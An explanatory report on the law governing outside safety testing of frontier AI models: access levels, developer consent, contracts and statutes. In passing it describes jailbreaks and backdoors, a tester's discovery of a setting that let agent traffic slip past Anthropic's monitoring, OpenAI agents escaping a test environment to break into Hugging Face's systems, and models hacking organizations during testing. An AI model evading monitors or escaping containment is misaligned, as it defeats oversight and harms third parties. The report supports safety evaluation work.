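# The legal basis for outside safety testing of frontier AI models: developer consent and statutory access

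## Who tests frontier models, and in what legal position

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make such models, and they mostly keep them on their own servers, so that everyone else reaches the model through an interface the company controls. Safety testing is the attempt to find out, preferably before release, what harm the model could do or help someone do, and whether the protections around it hold. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model, does a lot of this testing itself. Outsiders do some of it too, and they need a way in: either the developer agrees to admit them or a law obliges it to. (Some companies publish their models for download. Anyone can then test a copy, and the problem of getting in mostly disappears.)

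### What outside testers look for

In most tests, the tester gives the model questions or scenarios and analyzes its responses. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe four types of test. A dangerous capability assessment tests whether the model could, for example, help someone develop a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. A propensity assessment tests whether the model tends to do things nobody wants it to do, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging a task. Safeguard testing attacks the model's protections, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals. Human uplift evaluations measure how far a malicious person could get with a real harmful task with the model's help.

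*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for involving outsiders in safety testing. Companies in other industries have a poor record of "checking their own homework," and many of the details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, so developers can't publish everything and let the public judge. Someone outside the company therefore has to examine the confidential material and report a conclusion that others can rely on. Anthropic describes its own position in much the same way in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to outside evaluators and has them report on the risks.

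Outsiders also think of tests that the developer's staff did not. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether a result means much outside the test setting. This uncertainty is a reason to want more time and better access, and on those points the tester's interests begin to diverge from the developer's.

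### Four kinds of tester

Some researchers test frontier models without the developer's invitation, using ordinary customer accounts. The developer has agreed to nothing beyond its usual terms of use, and the researchers can test a model only after release, with its guardrails on and a cap on queries. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that guardrails can hide what a model is capable of and that the cap may leave researchers with too few samples to draw statistical conclusions. Researchers may also lose their accounts or face legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions one proposed remedy, a "safe harbor" that would protect evaluators acting in good faith from legal retaliation and account suspension.

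Private evaluators test models at the developer's invitation. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit to which Anthropic began giving employee-like access in October 2026. Others include SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, and the consulting firm Accenture. Typically, the developer either opts in to an evaluation or commissions and pays for it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Those terms are usually set in a contract written for the particular evaluation, which the public rarely sees.

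The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, are public bodies, but their access to models depends on agreement with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes the testing under these agreements as voluntary. Testing by agreement can still cover many models. Hurel and colleagues count 30 that the British institute assessed in two years.

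An expert appointed by a regulator does not need the developer's invitation. Such experts are still unusual in AI, though the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. They are more familiar in other industries, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, the bank must give the inspectors a lockable room with their own workstations, and they get read-only access to the relevant systems.

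Some testers fit none of these descriptions neatly. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with the statute, but each developer chooses which private firm to use.

### What a tester can see

"Access" is a broad enough term that two testers who have it may be doing quite different jobs. The January 2026 taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues divides access into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time.

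The most limited form of access is black-box access, in which the tester sends prompts and reads the outputs. Even then, the developer can give testers much more than it gives customers. It may supply a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, turn off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, or share checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It may also show the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. Testers can use this access to find dangerous capabilities and working jailbreaks. The reasoning text helps them tell a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. But prompting alone can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and it has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger.

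Grey-box access lets the tester see some of a model's internals, such as the scores it assigns to each possible next piece of text. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in fifty thousand tries, a tester who can only sample its answers may never see it, but the scores can show that the answer is possible and roughly how likely it is. Grey-box access also includes fine-tuning, or further training on data the tester chooses. This can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not, which gives the tester a better idea of the worst case.

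White-box access lets a tester examine everything in a model, including the internal signals that pass through it as it works, and retrain it toward any objective. Hurel and colleagues include access to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, at this level. A tester can look for internal traces of lying, or alter the model's internal states to draw out behavior that no prompt had revealed. Developers also have the most to fear from theft at this level, although the weights can stay on their servers while the tester works through a restricted interface or on site. Charnock and colleagues report that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

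These labels are not fully settled. The January taxonomy classifies raw chains of thought as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who build on that taxonomy, classify them as grey-box. An agreement that promises only "black-box access" could therefore leave the two sides with different ideas of what the developer must provide.

How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model's internals they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to internals in estimating whether a model treats two groups differently. In detecting lies by language models, seeing one layer of internals helped a lot, but seeing further layers added little.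 Access to internals mattered most when the auditor had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to some other input as its response to the tester's query. The audited models were small classifiers and open language models, so the size of these effects may differ for frontier models. The last result is still relevant to any tester who relies on the developer to report the model's responses.

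Information about the model includes the contents of its training data, how the company deploys it, its safeguards and the results of the company's own tests. A tester with access to internal records can check the company's public claims against what its staff wrote down. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In another exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

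Some problems are almost impossible to find without access to staff and live systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. The employee found that changing a single setting would cause the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, making that traffic much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

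Even outside investigators who work on a developer's premises may have limited access. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues list the limits on the investigation: the two sides had agreed on seven questions beforehand, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

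The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that testers given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

The same paper combines all this into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper assumes at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3.

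### Liberty, claim, duty and power

A tester can have deep access but a weak legal position. Someone who works in the company's offices and can log in to its monitoring systems may have no legal recourse if the company withdraws that access, while an expert who can only query the model may be backed by a regulator's order. People tend to say that both have a "right" to test, which obscures this difference.

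In a 1913 law journal article, *Fundamental Legal Conceptions*, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "right" for several different relations between people. He set out each relation together with what it means for the other person. Scholars still argue over the details, but his scheme is widely accepted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

A liberty, which Hohfeld called a "privilege", is the absence of a duty not to do something. If a developer's terms of use forbid attempts to break its new safety filter, and the developer then tells a researcher she may try, she no longer has a duty to leave the filter alone. But the developer has not promised to keep the filter online or her account open. Hohfeld's example was a salad whose owners tell a man that he may eat it if he can, without agreeing to stay out of his way. He would wrong nobody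 by eating it, but the owners could still hold on to the dish without wronging him.

A claim is a right in the strict sense, and it always corresponds to a duty owed by someone else. If a developer contracts to keep a pre-release model running for an evaluator for 20 business days, the developer has a duty to do so and the evaluator has a claim against the developer. Similarly, an evaluator who signs a nondisclosure agreement has a duty not to disclose what it covers, and the developer has the corresponding claim.

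A power is the ability to change somebody's legal position by one's own decision. A regulator has one if a statute authorizes it to order a developer to open a model to testing. The developer has no duty to do so until the regulator gives the order, and then has that duty whether or not it agrees. Hohfeld's term for the developer's position before the order is "liability," meaning exposure to having a duty imposed. His example was a citizen who is liable for jury service but has no duty to serve until the court calls him.

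Private parties have powers as well. A developer that has given mere permission can normally withdraw it, which restores the tester's duty to keep out. But where a public agency has no power over a developer, the developer has what Hohfeld called an immunity, and a formal letter from the agency does not change that.

### The tester on day ten

Developers sometimes give testers less than they agreed to. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but that it got four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" in these arrangements. A developer could cut testing short because of what a tester found, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI did so with SecureBio.

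An outside tester's options after a developer cuts off its access may depend on their agreement and on what kind of body the tester is. Suppose a developer agrees to give a tester thirty days with a new model before release. On day ten, the tester reports that the model, with a little prompting, gives usable help in planning an attack on a power grid. The developer ends the tester's access that afternoon and keeps its release date. The agreement could be a friendly email or a signed contract, possibly with an exit clause, which Charnock and colleagues mention in their paper on embedded assessments as a way for developers to withdraw before any findings come out. The tester could be a nonprofit, a government institute or a regulator's expert.

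## Permission: what a developer can make lawful and what it cannot

If the friendly email was the only agreement behind those ten days of testing, the tester probably could not have enforced it, but it still made the testing lawful. Without it, the tester might have faced a lawsuit or, less probably, a prosecution, because several bodies of law protect developers from people who probe their systems without permission. Since these laws protect the developer, its consent can make the testing lawful under them. Its consent does not remove the limits set by other laws, which protect children, users or national security.

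### Terms of service

Researchers who test a model through an ordinary account have accepted the developer's terms of service, including a usage policy that lists what customers may not do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that these policies generally forbid inputs that draw out undesirable answers, including many that break no law, and that violating the policy violates the terms. Writing such inputs is a routine part of safety testing. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), company policies do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess a threat to US national security.

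A developer could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show much loss from a few hundred hostile prompts, and closing the account is quicker and cheaper. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six developers and found that few had an adequate way for a suspended researcher to appeal.

The developer can easily remove this barrier by agreeing that the clause does not apply to a particular researcher testing a particular model in specified ways. That agreement needs to come from someone who can speak for the company, since an engineer's encouraging message may not override the written terms.

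### Computer misuse

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. The computer's owner can also sue, usually after showing at least $5,000 in losses. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms violated the Act. If it did, many tests of AI models would have been federal crimes.

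In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because people do so only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. A bad purpose does not make permitted access unauthorized. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down for a given person, but left open whether the gate must be technical or can also be a contract or written policy.

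A researcher who types a forbidden prompt into her own account seems much like Van Buren, because she is allowed to use the model but is using it for something the company dislikes. If her prompt gets the system to open another customer's files, she has gone through a closed gate. Jailbreaks are harder to classify because they defeat a filter without opening any new part of the computer, and the Court's reasoning does not settle whether a safety filter is a gate.

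*hiQ v. LinkedIn* is the other case that researchers tend to cite. hiQ, a data analytics company, copied public LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that this probably did not violate the Act, because anyone could see the profiles without logging in. The decision is less useful to someone testing a frontier model, which usually requires an account. Conduct that does not violate the Act can also still breach a contract. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

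NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, concluded in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that *Van Buren* and similar cases had not ended independent researchers' fears of legal action. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and testing a model for bias or bad medical advice may not count as security research.

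The developer's consent resolves the problem because the statute does not prohibit authorized access. Similarly, under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized only if the person is not entitled to control that access and lacks the consent of someone who is.

### Digital locks and trade secrets

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so researchers worried that getting around a model's protections might violate the section. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One exemption already covered good-faith security research when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another in the 2024 round. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies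 Proposed AI Security Research Exemption* (2024) describes his proposed exemption as covering research into biases in generative AI systems and the sharing of findings and methods.

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, advised against the proposed exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian denied the petition that October. NTIA had taken a different view. Perlmutter accepted that the research was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to deal with it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes her as writing that the researchers' difficulties "arise from third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the petitioners had too little evidence that the section was deterring anyone.

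The denial was partly good news for testers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Office made clear that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. A researcher who breaks the encryption around a model's software could still face a claim. Perlmutter's reasoning also shows that an exemption would have achieved little, because it would have protected researchers only from claims under section 1201, and the company could still have closed their accounts.

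Consent also matters under Section 1201, which defines circumvention as getting past a measure "without the authority of the copyright owner." A tester who has the developer's authority to bypass a lock on the developer's own software is therefore not circumventing it in the legal sense.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For a frontier developer, this includes the weights, the training methods and many internal test results. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person misappropriates a secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by using or disclosing it without consent when they had reason to know they should not. Improper means include theft and bribery but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it. Asking a public model questions and drawing conclusions from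 its answers therefore seems fairly safe, although this is less clear if a contract forbids reverse engineering. Companies do sometimes argue that prompting a model misappropriated their trade secrets. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had used crafted prompts to extract the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's model.

Trade secrets matter more when a tester wants internal records. METR, for example, read passages that Anthropic had cut from a public risk report. Anthropic could have sued an outsider for taking this material, but its consent made METR's reading lawful. That consent did not by itself make it lawful for METR to pass the material on, because permission to see a secret is separate from permission to disclose it, and developers usually give only permission to see it.

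### How far permission goes, and how it ends

A developer's permission covers only what the developer agreed to. A researcher invited to attack a developer's safety filter does not have permission to look for holes in its payroll system. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring system had Anthropic's agreement. A prosecutor could plausibly have brought a case against a stranger who made the same attack without permission.

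A developer's permission also covers only its own systems. OpenAI could authorize any test on its own computers, but it could not authorize agents to break into Hugging Face's systems, as they did. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) mentions a series of cases in which frontier models hacked organizations, including governments, during testing. The US computer misuse statute punishes intentional access, so a tester whose agent escapes by accident may have committed no crime. But the developer's consent would not defeat a claim from the organization whose systems the agent entered. A tester who gives a model access to the open internet needs either effective containment or the agreement of the owners of any systems the model might reach.

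A developer can withdraw permission easily. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook through users who had agreed to this. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, but Power Ventures continued, switching internet addresses when Facebook blocked it. A federal appeals court held that its access after the letter was unauthorized, but that a breach of Facebook's terms would not have been enough without the letter. The later decision in *Van Buren* may have changed how courts would treat a letter with no technical block behind it, but few testers would probably risk ignoring one.

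Once the developer sends its message withdrawing permission on the afternoon of day ten, the tester must again keep out. The ten days of testing remain lawful, and the tester still knows the result about the power grid. If the tester agreed to confidentiality, that duty normally continues after access ends. The tester has grounds to complain about losing the remaining twenty days only if the developer made a binding promise of thirty.

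### Promises not to pursue researchers

Researchers who need individual permission depend on the company to answer their requests. Harrington and Vermeulen describe developers as gatekeepers who can favor work that fits their own priorities or threatens them less commercially. Under a safe harbor, the company instead announces in advance that it will not take action against anyone who tests its system in good faith and follows published rules, so researchers need not ask individually.

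Software companies have for years given permission to people who look for security flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed two commitments for AI developers. In a legal safe harbor, the developer promises not to sue. In a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing legitimate work. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024.

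At the White House in July 2023, many of the leading companies pledged to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI found in February 2025 that they had carried this out unevenly and that none of the seven major developers it reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Some companies reward people for finding security flaws, but policies written for that purpose may not cover a researcher who gets a model to give instructions for a poison. Harrington and Vermeulen also thought that existing safe harbors might be too weak to stop legal risk from discouraging research.

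Legislators could create a safe harbor without companies' consent. The think tank FAS has proposed that Congress protect independent research on AI safety. State legislators have so far concentrated on developers. On the related question of security researchers who use AI in their work, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found no safe harbor in any of ten state bills on frontier AI.

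Companies have a fair reason to hesitate, because a researcher trying to get a nerve agent recipe looks the same on their servers as someone who wants a nerve agent, and anyone caught could claim to be doing research. Strict reporting rules help somewhat. So would having someone trustworthy vet the researchers beforehand, and Harrington and Vermeulen recommend an access program run by an independent intermediary, which would also keep the developer from choosing the researchers.

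Even a generous safe harbor gives a researcher much less than a right of access. In Hohfeld's terms, a binding promise not to sue places only that duty on the company. The company has no duty to supply a model before release, switch off its filters, show the chain of thought or keep an old version running while the researcher repeats an experiment. It can also close her account without breaking its promise. A technical safe harbor goes further by protecting the account, but the account still gives her only the product that every customer gets. Neither promise binds prosecutors or other companies whose systems the test touches.

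### Testing a copy of one's own

Much of the trouble comes from the developer's control of the servers, so it does not arise with open-weight models, which anyone can download. A researcher who downloads the weights runs the model on her own computer, so she is not accessing anybody else's. Published weights are also no longer secret. The developer cannot close her account, cap her queries or quietly change the model mid-study. She can fine-tune the model and examine its internals, which is roughly white-box access.

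She still needs a license, because the developer may hold copyright in what it published. Apache 2.0, a very permissive license that many developers use, grants perpetual and irrevocable copyright permission. Meta's licenses for its Llama models are stricter. They forbid certain uses and let Meta terminate the license for a breach. In practice, a developer will have trouble noticing what someone does on a private machine, let alone stopping it.

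A download does not include the training data, the company's internal test results or the monitoring the company runs around its hosted version. A researcher can therefore learn a lot about the model's capabilities but relatively little about how safely the company operates it. Having a copy also does not exempt her from the criminal law.

### Child abuse imagery

Image models can produce sexual images of children, and a tester would normally check for this by trying to generate them. In Britain, a tester who succeeds commits a crime, because making or possessing such images is illegal however they are produced. Until recently, no defense covered a company testing its own model. The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are legally blocked from this testing or face serious legal risk if they try it, so they cannot check whether their safeguards work. AISI's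 *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* notes that most of them have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. A developer's consent does not make the testing lawful, because the prohibition protects children and applies to the developer as much as to the tester.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on June 29, 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorized testers a defense. The testing must aim to find out whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to create such material. Section 112 lists the offenses that the defense may cover, including those involving indecent images of children, extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made without their consent. It also lists a new offense of making or possessing an AI tool designed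 to produce child abuse images, which Parliament left to the government to bring into force separately.

Section 111 only gives the Secretary of State the power to create the defense through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The Secretary of State must then authorize the particular tester, which does not require a vote in Parliament. Someone who runs these tests before then cannot rely on the section. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorization, charge fees for it, let the Secretary of State suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching its conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

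AISI expects the government to authorize a small number of organizations, such as AI developers and charities. It is working with the Home Office on safeguards to keep the images from leaking, limit the tests and protect the people who review the results. A minister told the House of Lords, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), that testers would work under "strict mandatory operational safeguards."

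An authorization of this kind permits the tester to act, but it does not require the developer to open its model to anyone. Section 112 also does not list any computer misuse offense, so a charity that wanted to test a closed model before release would need the state's authorization for the images and the developer's permission for the access. In Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomes the change but says that the testing should be mandatory.

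The law is less clear for American testers. *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that some AI-generated images of this kind are constitutionally protected speech and some are not. A tester cannot know beforehand which kind the model will produce. CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, a commentary published during the scandal over sexualized images from xAI's Grok chatbot, argues that current law does not adequately protect well-meaning testers from prosecution and asks Congress for a safe harbor. The child safety organization Thorn has the expertise to do more of this testing, but one of its staff says in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that it holds back because nobody is sure which parts are legally risky. Pfefferkorn suggests in the same article that Congress could limit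 immunity to a company's employees and contractors, to keep out offenders posing as researchers. Independent testers would then need the developer's consent to qualify for immunity.

The law is also uncertain in Germany. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that developers, and researchers who publish a model, may be criminally liable there for abuse images that others generate with it.

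### Nuclear secrets

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the rule applies even when it did not come from the government. In 1979 a federal court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided how far the doctrine can restrict a private citizen.

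A model trained on most of the public literature could conceivably do what the magazine's author did. A private tester who gets a bomb design from the model may be holding Restricted Data if the design is correct, but the test has shown little danger if it is not. The tester may be unable to tell whether it is correct without classified knowledge. Passing the design on could be a crime if the tester had reason to believe it would harm the United States.

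A developer and a tester cannot agree between themselves to give the tester access to classified nuclear information. The tester needs a security clearance and authorization from the Department of Energy. Anthropic therefore turned to the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff have tested its models for nuclear risks since 2024 and can compare the models' answers with the classified information.

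### Users' conversations

Real conversations with users are some of the best evidence about a model's safety. A tester could use them to see how often people try to misuse the model and how often they succeed. The developer stores these conversations, but they contain other people's medical worries, love affairs and company secrets.

In the United States, the main federal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, with some exceptions. The most useful exception for testers is consent from a party to the communication, normally the user. Another covers disclosures needed to run the service or protect the provider's own rights and property, but a study by an outside nonprofit might not fit it. A government institute faces more obstacles than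 a private tester, because the Act generally requires a warrant or other legal process when the government compels disclosure, and a provider may volunteer contents to the government only under one of the exceptions.

Congress wrote the Act with email and data storage in mind, and it is uncertain how it applies to a chatbot. If a message to Claude is a message to Anthropic, then Anthropic may be a party to the conversation and able to consent to its disclosure. If Anthropic only carries the message, as the postal service does, it cannot consent. A careful developer would get users' agreement in clear terms before handing over anything those users wrote.

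In Europe the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. The developer needs a lawful basis for sharing it, and the tester needs one for using it. That basis could be, for example, the user's consent, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that outweighs the user's own, which a safety study might well have. Data about health, religion, sexuality and a few other subjects has stricter protection, and the parties generally need explicit consent or a specific exception to share or use it, such as one for scientific research under EU or national law. Sending data to a tester outside the EU is subject to additional rules.

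Sharing less data is often the practical solution. NTIA mentions limiting what testers collect and obscuring sensitive details before storing anything. The GDPR does not cover properly anonymized data, but free-flowing conversations are hard to anonymize because people identify themselves in passing. Records of how a developer's own staff use its models are easier to share under the American statute because that use is not a service to the public, though European employees keep their data protection rights at work.

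### Items that need an export license

Governments restrict the export of technology with military uses. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in California. If that export requires a license, only the Commerce Department can grant it. A developer that invites a French evaluator to test its model still breaks the law if it shares controlled technical data without a required license.

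These rules' coverage of frontier models has changed more than once. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but in May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 it used its export-control powers again, in a directive to Anthropic. Published technology is generally outside the regulations, so a foreign researcher can usually download open weights without a license but may need one to examine the internals of a closed model.

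Governments can also stop tests that the developer and the tester both want. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models. By October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing frontier models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

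## Contract: access promised to private evaluators

A developer that has only given permission for testing can end it at any time. If the developer has made a contract, ending the testing early may breach it, and the evaluator can ask a court for a remedy. Most contracts between developers and private evaluators are confidential, but in October and November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and some of their evaluators publicly described parts of theirs.

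### What makes a promise binding

Contract law varies by country and by American state, but courts in the United States and England require broadly the same things before they enforce a promise.

The parties must have intended to be legally bound, which a court judges from their words and conduct. Companies that sign a detailed agreement normally meet this requirement. They can avoid being bound by stating that the document creates no legal obligations, as many memoranda of understanding do, but a binding promise elsewhere can still create them. The American drug companies SIGA and PharmAthene had a term sheet for a smallpox drug that was marked "non-binding," but they had also promised, in signed contracts, to negotiate in good faith along its lines. SIGA later demanded terms far more favorable to itself, and the Delaware courts eventually made it pay PharmAthene about $113 million plus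 interest.

The terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether a party broke them. "Thirty days with the release version, filters off, up to 100,000 queries a day" is definite. "Employee-like access" probably isn't definite enough on its own, because employees of the same company can have very different access. A court can fill small gaps with reasonable terms, but if the parties left the access to be settled later, they may have agreed only to negotiate.

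Each side must also give something, which lawyers call consideration, in exchange for the other's promise. Consideration need not be money. An evaluator gives enough if it promises to keep secrets or to show the developer its findings before publishing them. But a developer that promises only whatever access it chooses to give has promised nothing, so it has not given consideration.

A tester without a contract may still have a claim under American law. If the developer made a promise that it should have expected the tester to act on, and the tester did so, a court may enforce the promise as far as fairness requires. In practice, this often means the developer repays the tester's wasted costs. English courts generally accept this argument only as a defense.

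### What a court would order

The usual remedy for breach is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the contract had been performed. An evaluator that gives its reports away loses no profits when a developer cuts off its access. It can claim for staff and computing it paid for and could not use, if it can prove the amounts, but a large developer might hardly notice the expense. The award also doesn't reflect the danger to people whom a badly tested model might hurt, because they are not parties to the contract.

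A court can also order the developer to keep its promise (specific performance), but normally only when money would be an inadequate remedy. The evaluator has a decent argument that it would be, because nobody else can supply the model and the value of the lost findings is hard to calculate. But courts dislike forcing hostile parties to go on cooperating under a judge's supervision. In 1997 the House of Lords refused to make the owner of Safeway keep a loss-making supermarket open for the rest of its lease, partly for this reason. An order to keep one fixed version of a model online for twenty more days would be much easier to supervise than an order to restore employee-like access, which would require the developer to maintain accounts, answer questions and let the evaluators into its offices.

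A lawsuit may also take too long to help the evaluator, since it can last years and the release may be a week away. To get access sooner, the evaluator would need a preliminary injunction. An American federal court generally requires the evaluator to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest are in its favor. Even then, the injunction would only restore the evaluator's access. The developer could still release the model before the testing finished, unless it had also promised to wait.

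A right to publish is easier to use than a right of access, because the evaluator can put a report on its website without the developer's cooperation. If the developer objects, it has to sue, and the evaluator can cite the contract in its defense. If the evaluator has promised secrecy, however, the contract supports the developer. Courts order people to keep confidences more readily than they order people to keep working together, because a secrecy order only requires someone to refrain from disclosure. An evaluator with limited bargaining power might therefore do better to focus on the publication clause than on the access clause.

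### Day ten under three agreements

The tester in the earlier example lost access on day ten of the thirty it was promised, after reporting that the model could help plan an attack on a power grid.

If the developer made the promise in a friendly email and the tester gave nothing in return, the tester probably has no claim to the other twenty days of access. If the tester had rented computing for the whole month because of the email, an American court might make the developer pay for the unused portion.

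A memorandum might specify the thirty days, name a contact on each side and state that it is not legally binding. A developer that broke its promise would then look worse, because people could compare its conduct with a signed document, but the tester would still have no legal claim. Such memoranda sometimes make only the confidentiality clause binding, which would leave the tester with a legal duty of secrecy but no legal right to access.

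If a developer cuts off a tester that has a contract, the tester's rights depend mostly on the termination clause. If the clause lets the developer end the contract at any time for any reason, the cutoff breaks no promise. The tester could argue that cutting off access to bury a finding violates the duty of good faith that American courts read into contracts, but courts seldom let that duty override an express right to terminate. If the clause requires fourteen days' notice, the tester has a claim to two more weeks of access, or to damages for losing them. If the clause allows termination only for specified causes, such as a leak, a cutoff without one is a breach, and the tester may recover its wasted costs, though long after the model's release.

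The confidentiality and publication clauses, which usually outlast termination, determine what the tester may do with the power grid result. If they allow the tester to publish its conclusion and say that its access ended on day ten, it can warn people before the release without going to court. Otherwise, it has fewer options. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from trade secret claims if they confidentially tell a government official about a secret solely to report a suspected violation of law, but releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law.

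### The October dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

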